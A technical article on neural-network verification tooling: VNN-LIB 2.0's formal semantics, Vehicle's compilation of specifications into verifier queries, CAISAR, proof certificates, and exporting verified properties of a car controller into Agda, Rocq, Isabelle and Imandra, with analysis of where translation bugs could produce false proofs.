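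Constants raise a smaller issue in floating-point queries. The decimal 1.1 has no exact binary representation, so a theory that accepts it as a float64 also has to specify how to round it. That rounding could move a bound slightly inwards after an author has rounded it outwards. The bounds in the query for Property 3 are wide enough to allow for this.

### What the Agda version proves

Roy and colleagues wrote out the whole standard in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The frozen version accompanying their paper is *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026). Agda normally accepts a function only if it covers every case and always terminates, so a semantics written as such a function gives every well-typed query a meaning. In a definition on paper, it is easy to overlook a query that has no meaning, particularly when typing and semantics both depend on many external parts.

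The result is about the language itself. It doesn't show that any verifier answers queries correctly or that any compiler generates the right ones, although Roy and colleagues intend the library as a basis for such proofs. It also holds for every network theory, including incorrect ones. For example, Agda would accept a theory in which ReLU returned its input unchanged.

Nobody appears to have formalised a concrete ONNX opset as a network theory yet. Roy and colleagues report none, and they define the language so that it doesn't need one. In earlier work, including *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), researchers expected the formal definitions to come from SONNX. SONNX's verified operators would be a natural starting point, but they are in Why3 and cover only part of an opset. *TorchLean* has an explicit semantics for finite-precision arithmetic, and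 its developers tested it on small competition-style problems in ONNX and VNN-LIB, but somebody would have to restate its Lean definitions in Agda.

Rounding may be the hardest part of this work. A network theory must assign each model a single function, but ONNX doesn't specify the order of additions, which can change the rounded result. Either a floating-point theory would have to choose one order and exclude hardware that uses another, or the definition of a theory would have to allow a set of possible results. `real` queries don't have this problem, so the easiest first target is a real-valued theory of a few common operators, which would be enough for ACAS Xu.

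### The code that tools call

Verifiers use a C++ library with a parser and a type checker, or the Python and Julia packages built on it, rather than running the Agda definitions. Daggitt described the draft parser as extracted automatically from the grammar, so it is unlikely to accept a different language. A grammar contains no typing rules, though, so somebody presumably wrote the type checker by hand. Roy and colleagues describe the library as compliant with their rules but report no proof of this.

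An easier alternative to a proof would be to run both versions on a large collection of correct and faulty queries. Daggitt lists the Agda library among those that can parse and check queries, so its results could serve as the reference.

A shared parser also makes some bugs harder to find. Under version 1.0, a disagreement between two verifiers' own parsers could expose a mistake. If every verifier uses the same library, a bug in it affects them all in the same way, and they will agree on the wrong answer. The change is worthwhile on balance, because one small library is much easier to test than a dozen private parsers. Developers also have a practical reason to switch, because Daggitt found the new parsers between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

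After type checking a query, the Python package *VNN-LIB Python* can simplify its arithmetic, convert it to the format of earlier competitions, or rewrite it in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or". These rewrites come after the last formally defined step, and each could lose counterexamples. In Property 6, for example, the intruder may be on the left or the right, and any of four other advisories may beat "clear of conflict", so the disjunctive normal form has 2 × 4 = 8 alternatives. If the code dropped one, a verifier could miss a fault that occurs only when the intruder is on the left and the advisory is "strong right".

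The semantics makes it possible in principle to prove the rewrite correct. The rewrite is correct if the old and new queries have the same meaning for every set of models, and Agda can express that statement without a formalization of ONNX. Such a proof would be a good early use of the library because it doesn't need a network theory.

The package's usage example passes only the query file to the parser, so each verifier probably has to compare the declared shapes with the ONNX file itself. Each verifier also has to build its own constraints after parsing. During the 2026 competition, some tools fell back on the 1.0 version of a query when they encountered an unfamiliar construct, as Ladner and colleagues report, so the new semantics didn't apply in those cases.

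### A certificate format, so far only proposed

VNN-LIB 2.0 defines queries and answers but not proofs. Roy and colleagues say they have received proposals for a standard certificate format and for queries about a network's derivatives, but give no details of either.

There is demand for a common proof format. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, and maintaining a separate checker for every entrant would be impractical. Duong, a developer of the verifier NeuralSAT, argues for a standard, compact, human-readable format. The format also has to suit verifiers with very different algorithms, but Marabou's proof trees reflect how Marabou searches.

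One candidate is *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), which defines certificates that don't depend on a particular verifier. All numbers in them are exact fractions. One type uses a list of multipliers, as Marabou does, to prove that a set of linear constraints has no solution. The other type proves that a new constraint follows from the existing ones. This second type could prove the bounds that Marabou calculates before its search, which its checkers currently accept without proof.

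The paper also proves that certificates of the first type can be short, because a contradiction in a system with d variables needs at most d + 1 constraints. The earlier certificate for the one-weight network with unscaled bounds reaches this limit, with four variables (x, z, y and a) and five constraints (two equations, plus one bound each on x, y and a). The limit applies to a single leaf of the proof tree, so it doesn't prevent the number of leaves from growing exponentially.

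Such a format would still start from the constraints C. The formal semantics allows a more ambitious theorem, in which c is the certificate:

*If the checker accepts c for the query q and the models M, then ⟦q⟧(M) is false.*

Unlike the Imandra theorem, this one refers to the query and the network files, so it would cover the whole link from Q to C. If an importer read the weight 2 as 20, the checker would have to detect the error. But ⟦q⟧(M) has no definite value until someone chooses a network theory, so the theorem can't be proved for real ONNX files until then.

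## Vehicle's compiler: from a readable specification to queries

VNN-LIB 2.0 defines what a query means, but whoever writes a query still has to scale the numbers and negate the property by hand. In Vehicle, the language whose developers named the embedding gap, a compiler does both. The user writes the property once, in metres or feet, and includes the scaling in the specification. The compiler translates the specification into queries for a verifier, a training objective for the network and code for a proof assistant.

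Some kind of generator is almost unavoidable for large inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for small images that takes one line to write in mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

### A specification in metres

The car in the cross-wind has a small controller network. It receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, and it returns a change in velocity. This specification is adapted from Daggitt and colleagues:

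```
type Input  = Tensor Real [2]
type Output = Tensor Real [1]

currentSensor  = 0
previousSensor = 1
velocity       = 0

@network
controller : Input -> Output

normalise : Input -> Input
normalise s = foreach i . (s ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

safeInput : Input -> Bool
safeInput s = -3.25 <= s ! currentSensor  <= 3.25 and
              -3.25 <= s ! previousSensor <= 3.25

safeOutput : Input -> Bool
safeOutput s =
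  let y = controller (normalise s) ! velocity in
  -1.25 < y + 2 * (s ! currentSensor) - (s ! previousSensor) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall s . safeInput s => safeOutput s
```

`Tensor Real [2]` is the type of lists of two real numbers, and `s ! i` is entry i of such a list. `foreach` builds a list entry by entry, whereas `forall` makes a claim about every possible value. The `@network` line declares the controller's type, and the user supplies its weights on the command line with an option such as `--network controller:controller.onnx`. The `@property` line marks the statement to verify. Everything in that statement is in metres except the one call to `normalise`.

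Two more declarations bring in outside values. `@parameter` takes a value given at compile time, and `@dataset` loads a data file. A drug-dosing study, *Vancomycert* (2026), uses parameters for a patient's fixed characteristics and loads the scaling statistics from a file. Loading them avoids copying errors like the rounded mean distance in CAISAR's ACAS Xu specification, but the readable text no longer contains the whole property. A reviewer of a robustness specification may see only the name `epsilon`, and a proof for 0.001 guarantees much less than one for 0.1.

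### What the type checker catches

The language is dependently typed, so a type can contain a value, such as the length of a list. According to Vehicle's tutorial, this lets the compiler detect an out-of-range index before anything runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 does this too, but Vehicle's types also cover user-defined functions.

Some published examples contain errors that the compiler would reject. The car specification in the paper that introduced Vehicle defines `currentPosition` but later uses `currentSensor`. It also declares `safeOutput` as a function of the controller's single output, although the function takes the two sensor readings. In Cordeiro and colleagues' image example, `robust` takes a label and then an image, but the property calls `robustAround` with the image first. If the name were corrected, the compiler would still reject the swapped arguments, because a label and an image have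 different types.

The type checker can't distinguish metres from scaled numbers, though. `normalise` takes an `Input` and returns an `Input`, so `controller s` and `controller (normalise s)` both type-check. A version of the same specification without `normalise` appears in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, which Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues published in 2026. That version is correct for a network that takes metres.

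Suppose somebody uses the shorter version for a network that takes scaled inputs and computes (previous input) − 2 × (current input). The expression in `safeOutput` is then always 0, so the property holds and the verifier can certify it. In the car, two readings of 3 metres become two inputs of 0.875, and the network returns −0.875. With the readings in metres, the expression is −0.875 + 2·3 − 3 = 2.125, which is above the limit of 1.25. A reviewer who knows about the scaling could spot the missing word in a text this short, but the same mistake would be much harder to spot in a file of scaled bounds.

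A specification can also be well typed and readable but still wrong. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) describe the compiler in *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers*, and include an example that joins the condition f(a) ≥ 0 for ten values of a with "and". The chain starts from `false` when it should start from `true`, so the result is false for every network. The example only illustrates a technical point about evaluation, and the mistake could never produce a false proof. However, the matching mistake of starting an "or" chain from `true` would make every network pass.

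### From "for all" to two queries

The compiler is a Haskell program. It interleaves its steps, but they are easier to follow one at a time. Here, s₀ and s₁ are the two readings in metres, and e is the expression y + 2s₀ − s₁.

1. **Insert the definitions.** The property becomes a single formula: for all s, if s₀ and s₁ are between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < e < 1.25.
2. **Turn "for all" into "exists".** The compiler looks for an s that makes the formula false and records that it must reverse the answer later.
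3. **Push the negation inward.** "Not (P implies Q)" becomes "P and not Q", "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", and "not (e < 1.25)" becomes "e ≥ 1.25". The compiler now needs readings within range for which e ≤ −1.25 or e ≥ 1.25.
4. **Replace the network.** The call to `controller` gets fresh input variables x₀ and x₁ and a fresh output variable y. The compiler adds the equations x₀ = (s₀ + 4)/8 and x₁ = (s₁ + 4)/8.
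5. **Solve for the user's variables.** The equations give s₀ = 8x₀ − 4 and s₁ = 8x₁ − 4. After substitution, e is 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4.
6. **Split at "or".** Each alternative becomes a separate query.

These are the queries that Daggitt and colleagues print for Marabou:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on x₀ and x₁ | 0.09375 to 0.90625 | 0.09375 to 0.90625 |
| Output constraint | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 | −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y ≤ −5.25 |
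| In metres | e ≤ −1.25 | e ≥ 1.25 |

The property holds if both queries are unsatisfiable. A perfect controller would return s₁ − 2s₀, making e zero. The sum 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y would then always be 4, halfway between 2.75 and 5.25, so neither query would have a solution. The faulty controller from the previous example makes the sum 6.125 when both inputs are 0.875, which satisfies the second query. Vehicle converts such a counterexample back to the user's units, so the engineer would see two readings of 3 metres.

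If a specification applies a network f to the same input a in two places, step 4 gives each occurrence its own variables, and the verifier may have to analyse two copies of the network. The compiler therefore merges applications whose inputs are equal. It can do this only after step 5, because two inputs may look different in the text and still be equal.

Merging different inputs could produce a false proof, while leaving equal inputs separate only takes extra time. In the earlier monotonicity query, for example, a wrong merge would turn y₁ > y₂ into y > y, so every network would seem monotonic.

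### Solving for the user's variables

In the car example, each reading has its own equation. In an example from Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, the network receives the sum and the difference of two quantities:

x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.

The user requires a₀ > 0 and a₁ > 0, but a query can mention only x₀ and x₁. Adding the equations gives 2a₀ = x₀ + x₁, and subtracting them gives 2a₁ = x₀ − x₁. The requirements therefore become

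0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0 and 0.5(x₀ − x₁) > 0.

For a₀ = 3 and a₁ = 1, the network receives 4 and 2, and the two expressions correctly return 3 and 1.

The compiler must group the terms correctly when it writes this out, because some grouping errors still produce a valid constraint. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the first constraint is `(> (* 0.5 (+ X[0] X[1])) 0.0)`. If the last two closing brackets both came after the 0.0, the comparison would have one argument instead of two, and any tool that follows the grammar would reject it. But `(> (+ (* 0.5 X[0]) X[1]) 0.0)` is well formed and means 0.5x₀ + x₁ > 0. The values a₀ = 0.125 and a₁ = 0.875 meet the user's requirements and give the network the inputs 1 and −0.75. The faulty constraint excludes these inputs because 0.5 − 0.75 is negative, so the verifier would miss any violation there.

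Sometimes the equations don't determine every variable. Suppose the network receives only x = a + b, where a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 0 and 2. The compiler substitutes a = x − b, which leaves b with two lower limits (0 and x − 1) and two upper limits (2 and x). A suitable b exists exactly when each lower limit is at most each upper limit, which simplifies to 0 ≤ x ≤ 3. Eliminating b this way is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. It can produce many inequalities, so the compiler uses it only when it has no equation left for a variable.

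All of this is exact for real numbers but not for floating-point numbers. If a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 0.00000001 in the sum-and-difference example, both the sum and the difference round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network receives 1 and 1. The query requires 0.5(x₀ − x₁) > 0, which is false for these inputs, even though the user's condition a₁ > 0 is true. The query therefore omits a case that the deployed system can encounter. The strip of omitted cases is extremely thin here, and an author could cover it by widening the bounds slightly before compilation.

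### One wrong negation

A property can contain several quantified statements joined by "and" and "or". The compiler stores it as a tree whose inner nodes are "and" or "or". Each leaf holds a list of queries and a flag that records whether the answer needs reversing. A leaf is true if at least one of its queries is satisfiable, unless the flag is set, in which case it is true if none of them is.

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey give this example:

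`(forall a . f a > 0) or (exists b . f b < -5)`

Take a network whose output always lies between −2 and −1. Both halves are false, so the property is false.

| Leaf | Query | Answer | Reverse it? | Leaf is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `forall a . f a > 0` | y ≤ 0 | satisfiable | yes | false |
| `exists b . f b < -5` | y < −5 | unsatisfiable | no | false |

If either flag were wrong, its leaf would become true, and so would the whole property. With the wrong flag on the second leaf, the verifier could even supply a valid certificate proving that no output is below −5, the fact that makes the second half of the property false.

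A wrong negation inside a query can do more damage. In step 3 for the car, "not (A and B)" must become "not A or not B". If the compiler kept the "and", the query would require e ≤ −1.25 and e ≥ 1.25 at the same time, so every controller would pass. A developer can easily test for this kind of bug by compiling the specification for a controller that is known to be bad. The same mistake in a hand-written query affects only that query, but nobody is likely to run such a test.

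Ordinary verification checks "for all" properties, where a query that allows too many solutions causes only false alarms. The same error in a query for an "exists" property can make a false claim look true, because any solution the verifier finds counts as proof. A compiler that supports both kinds of property therefore has to translate exactly.

The 2024 code appears to contain a mistake in replacing x ≠ y with `Or (Order Le x y) (Order Ge x y)`. If `Le` and `Ge` have their usual meanings, ≤ and ≥, this is true for all real x and y. For a network that always returns 0, the replacement would wrongly make `forall a . f a == 0` false and `exists a . f a != 0` true. Strict inequalities would be correct, and the working program may well use them. Running the network on the supposed solution would expose the mistake.

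The tree also assumes that every answer concerns the same network. The Vehicle user manual page *Verifying a specification* warns that the tool loads the network from disk repeatedly and doesn't detect changes to the file during a run. Suppose the original controller breaks only the upper limit on e and a retrained one breaks only the lower limit. If somebody replaces the file between the two queries, Marabou checks the lower limit on the original controller and the upper limit on the new one. Both queries are unsatisfiable, so Vehicle reports that the property holds, although neither controller satisfies it. A simple precaution is to make a read-only copy of the network before the run.

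### How strong the correctness claim is

The central claim is that the compiled queries are equisatisfiable with the original statement: one has a solution exactly when the other does, even though they use different variables. For the car, a network satisfies the specification if and only if neither query has a solution. The claim holds only if the algebraic solver in step 5 neither loses solutions nor adds false ones.

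The published accounts differ on how firmly the compiler's soundness has been established. In the paper that introduced Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues report a formal semantics for the core language and the query language, and an Agda proof that the compilation is sound. The compiler paper argues that its algorithm is sound but leaves a formal proof to future work. The most likely explanation seems to be that the Agda proof covers a simpler translation than the efficient one. The 2024 version includes short pen-and-paper proofs of two lemmas, but they show that the compiler can always continue when evaluation gets stuck, not that the final queries mean the same as the specification.

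None of these arguments covers the Haskell program itself, which also has to read the specification, write the query files, call Marabou and interpret its answers. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues accept that exporting a result to a proof assistant adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. They consider the risk of a mismatch in meaning low because the language is deliberately small.

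A few of the steps would be easy to check separately for each specification. For instance, to confirm that s₀ = 8x₀ − 4 is correct, a checker could substitute it into x₀ = (s₀ + 4)/8 and see whether the two sides agree. The compiler could emit its solutions, as Marabou emits multipliers. This would leave the negations and the flags to prove or test, which involve only a short list of rules.

If a property simplifies to true or false during compilation, the compiler marks it as trivial and produces no query for the verifier. There is then no certificate to check, so the result depends on the compiler alone.

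The semantics uses real numbers throughout, which corresponds to the `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey name three parts of the compiler that are unsound for floating-point numbers: the treatment of numerical comparisons, the rule for ≠ and the solver. The rule for ≠ is probably on the list because of NaN, a special floating-point value for undefined results. NaN is unequal to every number but neither smaller nor larger than any, so if x is NaN, "x ≠ y" is true but "x < y or x > y" is false.

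### Speed and limits

A compiler for image networks has to handle thousands of variables. If the user adds a fixed list c to a 784-pixel input a, a simple compiler would solve 784 equations of the form aᵢ + cᵢ = xᵢ and substitute each solution separately. Vehicle keeps the lists whole for as long as it can, so it solves a + c = x once. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe the scaling as optimal for a selection of common queries, even with more than 1,000 inputs and outputs.

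The number of queries is harder to control. Twenty two-way choices joined by "and" have over a million combinations, and for most verifiers, each combination must be a separate query. The compiler avoids some of this splitting by leaving the alternatives on one side of an "and" together if the other side already contains an equation for a variable. The number of queries also depends on how the user writes the specification, because an `if`, an "and" inside a "for all", or an "or" inside an "exists" is likely to add queries.

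Two restrictions come from the verifiers, and no compiler can remove them.

The relation between the user's variables and the network's inputs must be linear. Vehicle rejects `f [a * a * a]`, for example, even though every real number has exactly one cube root. Engineers sometimes scale quantities with a logarithm, and they would then have to write their specifications in terms of the scaled quantities, which brings back part of the embedding gap.

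A property also can't put an "exists" inside a "for all", or the reverse. For example, `forall y . exists x . f x == y` means that the network can produce every output. Finding a counterexample would require searching for an output and proving that no input produces it, but a query can express only a search. Separate quantifiers can still be joined by "and" or "or", since each gets its own leaf in the tree.

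It can be hard to see when a specification breaks these restrictions. A "for all" under a negation acts as an "exists", and an `if` inside an ordinary inequality may contain a quantifier. Some of the project's specifications are over 300 lines long, so the compiler uses its type checker to trace where a forbidden combination arises. An older version of Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* illustrates the problem with `forall x . not (forall x . f x != y)`. The example never introduces `y`, so the compiler should reject it before checking the quantifiers.

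### CAISAR puts the scaling in the network

CAISAR, developed at CEA, also lets users write properties in their own units. Vehicle solves the scaling equations and passes the original network to the verifier with scaled bounds, whereas CAISAR adds the scaling to the network as extra layers. The verifier therefore receives a larger ONNX file whose inputs are in feet and radians.

CAISAR extends Why3, the program-proof system that the SONNX group uses for its verified operators. Users write specifications in WhyML, Why3's language, with additions for networks, lists and datasets. CAISAR evaluates whatever it can in advance, which includes reading the files named in the specification. It then finds arithmetic that VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express and moves it into the network graph. For ACAS Xu's Property 1, it adds the scaling of the five inputs before the network and the reverse scaling of the scores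 after it, so the query can use the original threshold of 1,500. DNNV folds whole properties into a network for a similar reason.

This method never has to invert the scaling. In the sum-and-difference example, the query would keep a₀ > 0 and a₁ > 0, and an extra layer would compute x₀ and x₁. No case would disappear because of an inexact inverse, although a verifier that ignores rounding would still ignore rounding in the new layer. However, the verifier has to support more operators, and any certificate would be about the edited file instead of the one the engineer exported.

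CAISAR now solves the embedding gap, at least for simple scaling, as the Property 1 specification in *The CAISAR Platform* shows. Daggitt and colleagues had written that it didn't. Cordeiro and colleagues list other differences between CAISAR and Vehicle. CAISAR's types don't include the lengths of lists, so it can't catch some of the errors that Vehicle catches. But CAISAR supports many verifiers, including α-β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum, while Vehicle supports only Marabou.

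CAISAR's developers describe the rewritten formula as equivalent to the original but give no proof. The operations for networks and lists aren't defined in WhyML. Their meaning comes from the code that interprets them, so a Why3 proof can't currently cover them. CAISAR's test suite records the text sent to a verifier, which reveals any later change in the translation but doesn't show that the recorded text was correct.

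The paper also describes a VNN-LIB file as a statement to prove, as Demarchi and colleagues do in their cruise-control example. The software evidently handles the negation correctly, since its results on ACAS Xu are mostly as expected.

### What agreement between verifiers can reveal

CAISAR can send one specification to several verifiers. Its developers did this with ten ACAS Xu properties, running each once with the usual scaled bounds and once in the original units.

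On the scaled versions, nnenum proved eight properties and found violations of the other two. In the original units, it gave the same answer for seven and crashed on three because of a known bug in its ONNX reader. PyRAT proved six scaled properties but only two in the original units, and timed out on the rest. Putting the scaling in the network takes a lot of computation, partly because CAISAR handles each input number separately while verifiers are built for whole tensors.

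Marabou's Python interface, maraboupy, returned false counterexamples. In the original units, it returned them for Properties 4, 5, 9 and 10, all of which nnenum had proved. It also returned one for the scaled version of Property 10, which Marabou itself had verified. Running the network on these inputs would show that they are not counterexamples. CAISAR's developers suspect a precision problem, since CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers and the networks use 32-bit ones. They also found that Marabou and maraboupy read ONNX files differently, and reported this to Marabou's developers.

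A disagreement like this proves that there is a fault in at least one verifier or in how it reads its files. Agreement between verifiers is only weak evidence that CAISAR's own translation is correct, because they all receive the same translated network. If CAISAR subtracted the wrong mean distance, every verifier would analyse the same wrong function.

The comparison between scaled and original units is more informative, because the two versions reach the verifier by different routes. The seven matching answers from nnenum are evidence that CAISAR adds the scaling correctly, but a small error, such as a mean that was off by a few feet, would probably leave all seven unchanged.

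CAISAR's developers made a similar comparison for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. CAISAR translates these into its network format, while a specialised verifier called SAVer analyses them directly. The two agreed on all ten robustness questions, answering "robust" to eight and "not robust" to two. CAISAR with PyRAT took about 350 to 550 times as long as SAVer, roughly 20 seconds per question instead of a twentieth of a second, but speed hardly matters for a test of the translation. The two "not robust" answers are especially useful because a translation that lost every counterexample would have missed them.

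## A car and a drug-dosing device: carrying the result into a proof assistant

A property of the controller network isn't enough to show that the car stays on the road, because that also depends on the wind, the sensor and the software around the network. Vehicle can't describe any of these, so it exports the verified property to a proof assistant, where people write general mathematical proofs and a program checks every step. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues carried out such a proof for the car in four proof assistants (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and for a drug-dosing device in Rocq.

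### Two statements, two tools

Let N be the network, S the software that calls it and W a model of the physical world, so that W(S(N)) is the whole system. Φ is the requirement on the system, and ψ is a property of the network alone. The proof needs two statements:

- ψ(N) is true;
- for every function f, if ψ(f) is true, then Φ(W(S(f))) is true.

Marabou establishes the first statement, and a person proves the second in the proof assistant. Substituting N for f then gives Φ(W(S(N))). The second statement doesn't depend on the network's weights, so only Marabou has to run again after retraining.

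Some tools automatically analyse a network together with its surroundings. Daggitt and colleagues point out that these tools usually cover a limited number of time steps, rarely more than a few hundred. In a proof assistant, a person can use induction to cover any number of steps.

### Why the car stays on the road

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car's position must stay within 3 metres of the centre. The model advances one time unit at a step:

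1. The wind speed changes by at most 1.
2. The car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the new wind speed.
3. The sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
4. The controller receives the new reading and the previous one, and the software adds its output to the velocity.

The network property ψ is the one from the Vehicle specification. If both readings are within 3.25, then the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.

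Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem in Agda by induction in 2022, and a little arithmetic shows why it holds. Combining two successive steps eliminates the velocity and the wind speed:

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (change in wind) + (controller output)

By ψ, the controller output is (previous reading) − 2 × (current reading) + e, where e is between −1.25 and 1.25. Each reading is a position plus an error, so the positions cancel:

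next position = (change in wind) − 2 × (current error) + (previous error) + e

The first three terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and e is smaller than 1.25, so the total is less than 3. So the car is still on the road, its next reading is within 3.25, and ψ applies again. The car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, so it moves at most 1 metre in the first step.

These bounds leave no slack. If ψ had a limit of 1.3 instead of 1.25, the car could end up 3.05 metres from the centre and the induction would fail. The second half of the proof therefore also tests ψ. If somebody swapped the lower and upper input bounds in the specification, every network would satisfy ψ and Marabou's answer would be worthless. But such a ψ would imply nothing about the controller's output, so nobody could complete the proof in Agda.

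The test doesn't cover the compiler. If Vehicle swapped the bounds only when it wrote the queries, the exported ψ would be correct and the proof would still succeed. The 2022 paper prints an intermediate compilation step with the bounds swapped this way, 3.25 ≤ p₀ ≤ −3.25, though this is presumably a misprint.

The network in that paper had over 20,000 nodes, and Marabou solved both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Earlier formalisations in Coq (now Rocq) had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues admit that their network is far larger than such a simple task needs.

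### What each proof assistant receives

None of the four provers receives the network's weights. Vehicle exports the network's type and the property ψ, written in metres, and the prover treats the network as an unknown function. In Agda, the essential lines look roughly like this:

```
postulate controller : Input → Output

safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
safe = checkSpecification (record { cache = "car-result" })
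```

The word `postulate` declares a function without defining it. `checkSpecification` is a macro, code that Agda runs while it checks the file. The macro calls `vehicle validate`, which looks up the saved verdict in a folder called the verification cache. According to Vehicle's manual, the command also recomputes the hashes of the network and dataset files and stops with an error if any of them has changed. Marabou doesn't run again, because Agda may check a file several times a minute and verification can take hours.

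| Prover | The network | The property ψ | Link to the cached verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | postulated function | a definition that the macro fills in | yes |
| Rocq | opaque parameter | an axiom, or a lemma checked against the cache | yes, if the user asks for it |
| Isabelle/HOL | fixed parameter of a locale | an assumption of the locale | no |
| Imandra | opaque function | an axiom | no |

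An axiom is a statement that the prover accepts without proof. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reader who runs it can find the car's ψ. But the axiom doesn't refer to a network file, so if somebody retrains the network, the Rocq file stays the same and still passes.

The newer lemma fixes this. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* explains that if the user supplies the cache, Rocq runs a tactic (a small proof program) that accepts the saved verdict only if the recorded hashes still match. The files printed in the 2026 paper all contain axioms, including the dosing device's file, which the team exported with a cache. The lemma is safer but also easier to mistake for something Rocq has proved.

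In Isabelle/HOL, a locale is a named package of unknowns and assumptions, and every theorem proved inside it depends on those assumptions. A locale is probably the clearest of the four for a later reader. If no function can satisfy the assumed property, a locale also confines the problem to its own theorems, whereas an axiom would let users prove anything. Somebody could later supply a concrete function with a proof of ψ and remove the assumption. Until then, according to Vehicle's manual, the user is responsible for keeping the Isabelle file up to date.

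A contradiction is unlikely to expose a wrong verdict in any of these systems. If Marabou wrongly reported that the car's network satisfies ψ, the provers could not detect the error, because other functions do satisfy ψ.

### What the cache check misses

In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues admitted that a malicious or careless user could change the statement of `safe` in the Agda file without Vehicle detecting it. For example, suppose the car gets a cheaper sensor with errors of up to 0.3. The four terms now add up to less than 3 only if e stays within 1.1. A user could make the Agda proof work again by changing 1.25 to 1.1 and 3.25 to 3.3 in the generated file. The macro would succeed because the network's hash still matches and the cached verdict is still positive, even though Marabou has never checked the limit of 1.1.

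The 2022 version of Vehicle stored a hash of the generated Agda file but couldn't use the hash, because an Agda macro couldn't identify the file that had called it.

This doesn't seem to have changed. The current manual lists hashes of the specification, the networks and the datasets, but neither the manual nor the 2026 paper describes a check of the exported file. The generated files begin with a warning not to edit them by hand. It might be better for the macro to compare the statement it has to prove with the one Vehicle exported, since Agda lets macros inspect that statement. The comparison would have to include definitions such as `SafeInput`, because a user could make the same change there.

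Agda's caching causes another problem. Agda calls the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when the file's contents change, so if somebody retrains the network during a session, Agda may miss the change. Checking everything from scratch before a release would avoid this.

The cache also contains no certificate. It stores the queries and Marabou's verdict, and Vehicle's check compares hashes without examining any proof. Marabou's search is therefore back in the trusted computing base, from which certificates had removed it. Somebody could presumably edit the saved verdict too, so the hashes protect against accidents but not fraud. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were exploring certificates as a replacement for the hashes.

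### Sorting Booleans from propositions

The export also has to deal with a distinction that Vehicle hides from its users. In Vehicle, every condition has the type `Bool`. Agda and Rocq distinguish between a Boolean, which is a value the prover can compute, and a proposition, which is a statement that needs a proof. A small example, adapted from the 2026 paper, needs both:

```
opposite b = not b
step x     = if opposite (x <= 0) then 1 else 0
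claim      = opposite (forall x . f x <= step x)
```

In `step`, the condition must be a Boolean because the prover has to choose a branch. In `claim`, the condition covers every x and an unknown network f, so the prover can't decide it by calculation, and it must be a proposition. The single function `opposite` therefore needs two versions.

Vehicle produces them with its ordinary type checker. The compiler replaces every Boolean operation with an ambiguous one that may be either a Boolean or a proposition. It then requires the condition of an `if` to be a Boolean and a `forall` to be a proposition, and the type checker infers the rest. If it can't determine the types in a function such as `opposite` on its own, the compiler makes a separate copy for each way the specification uses the function. If a user puts a `forall` inside an `if` condition, the two requirements conflict, and Vehicle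 can report an error instead of generating invalid code.

Daggitt and colleagues give a soundness theorem for this pass. If the specification is well typed and the pass succeeds, the result is also well typed and differs only in its Boolean expressions, each of which is replaced by one or more expressions with the same meaning. The proof is short and done on paper. It assumes that the type checker, the constraint solvers and the copying step are correct, and these are most of the parts where a bug could occur.

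The argument also assumes that each Boolean operation has the right counterpart, but the paper's printed table for Booleans pairs "implies" with "or". These differ when P is true and Q is false, because "P implies Q" is then false while "P or Q" is true. The mistake may exist only in print, and it would not affect the car example, whose "implies" is a proposition rather than a Boolean.

The theorem does not cover the last step, in which a separate Haskell function for each prover writes the output as text. The printed Rocq file for the car shows why this step matters. The Agda file scales a reading x as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file omits the brackets and has x + 4/8, which means x + 0.5. A reading of 3 metres becomes 3.5 instead of 0.875. With two such readings, the perfect linear controller would return −24, and the expression in ψ would be −24 + 6 − 3 = −21. This is far outside the limit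 of 1.25, so the axiom as printed is false even for a perfect controller.

The real car would still be safe, because Marabou's queries used the correct scaling. But a Rocq theorem based on this file would describe a car with different software. A user could detect the error by trying to prove in Rocq that the scaling turns 3 into 0.875.

### Counting the trusted code

The 2026 paper gives these line counts for the export:

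| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell code in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Tensor library in the prover | 192 | 939 | 783 | 1,055 |
| Other library code in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |

Vehicle's connections to training frameworks and verifiers are much larger, with about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python. Not all of this code is in the trusted computing base. A bug in the training code may produce a bad network, but Marabou should then find a violation. The code that generates queries and interprets the answers must be correct, and the paper doesn't count its lines separately. Marabou and its ONNX reader are also in the trusted computing base.

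Daggitt and colleagues argue that the alternative to trusting the compiler is impractical. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside a prover supported three and had trouble scaling. Provers can't train networks, and they may be too slow to generate queries for large inputs. Anything built inside one prover would also be useless in the others. They also point out that Vehicle's language is small and that the compiler simplifies each specification before exporting it.

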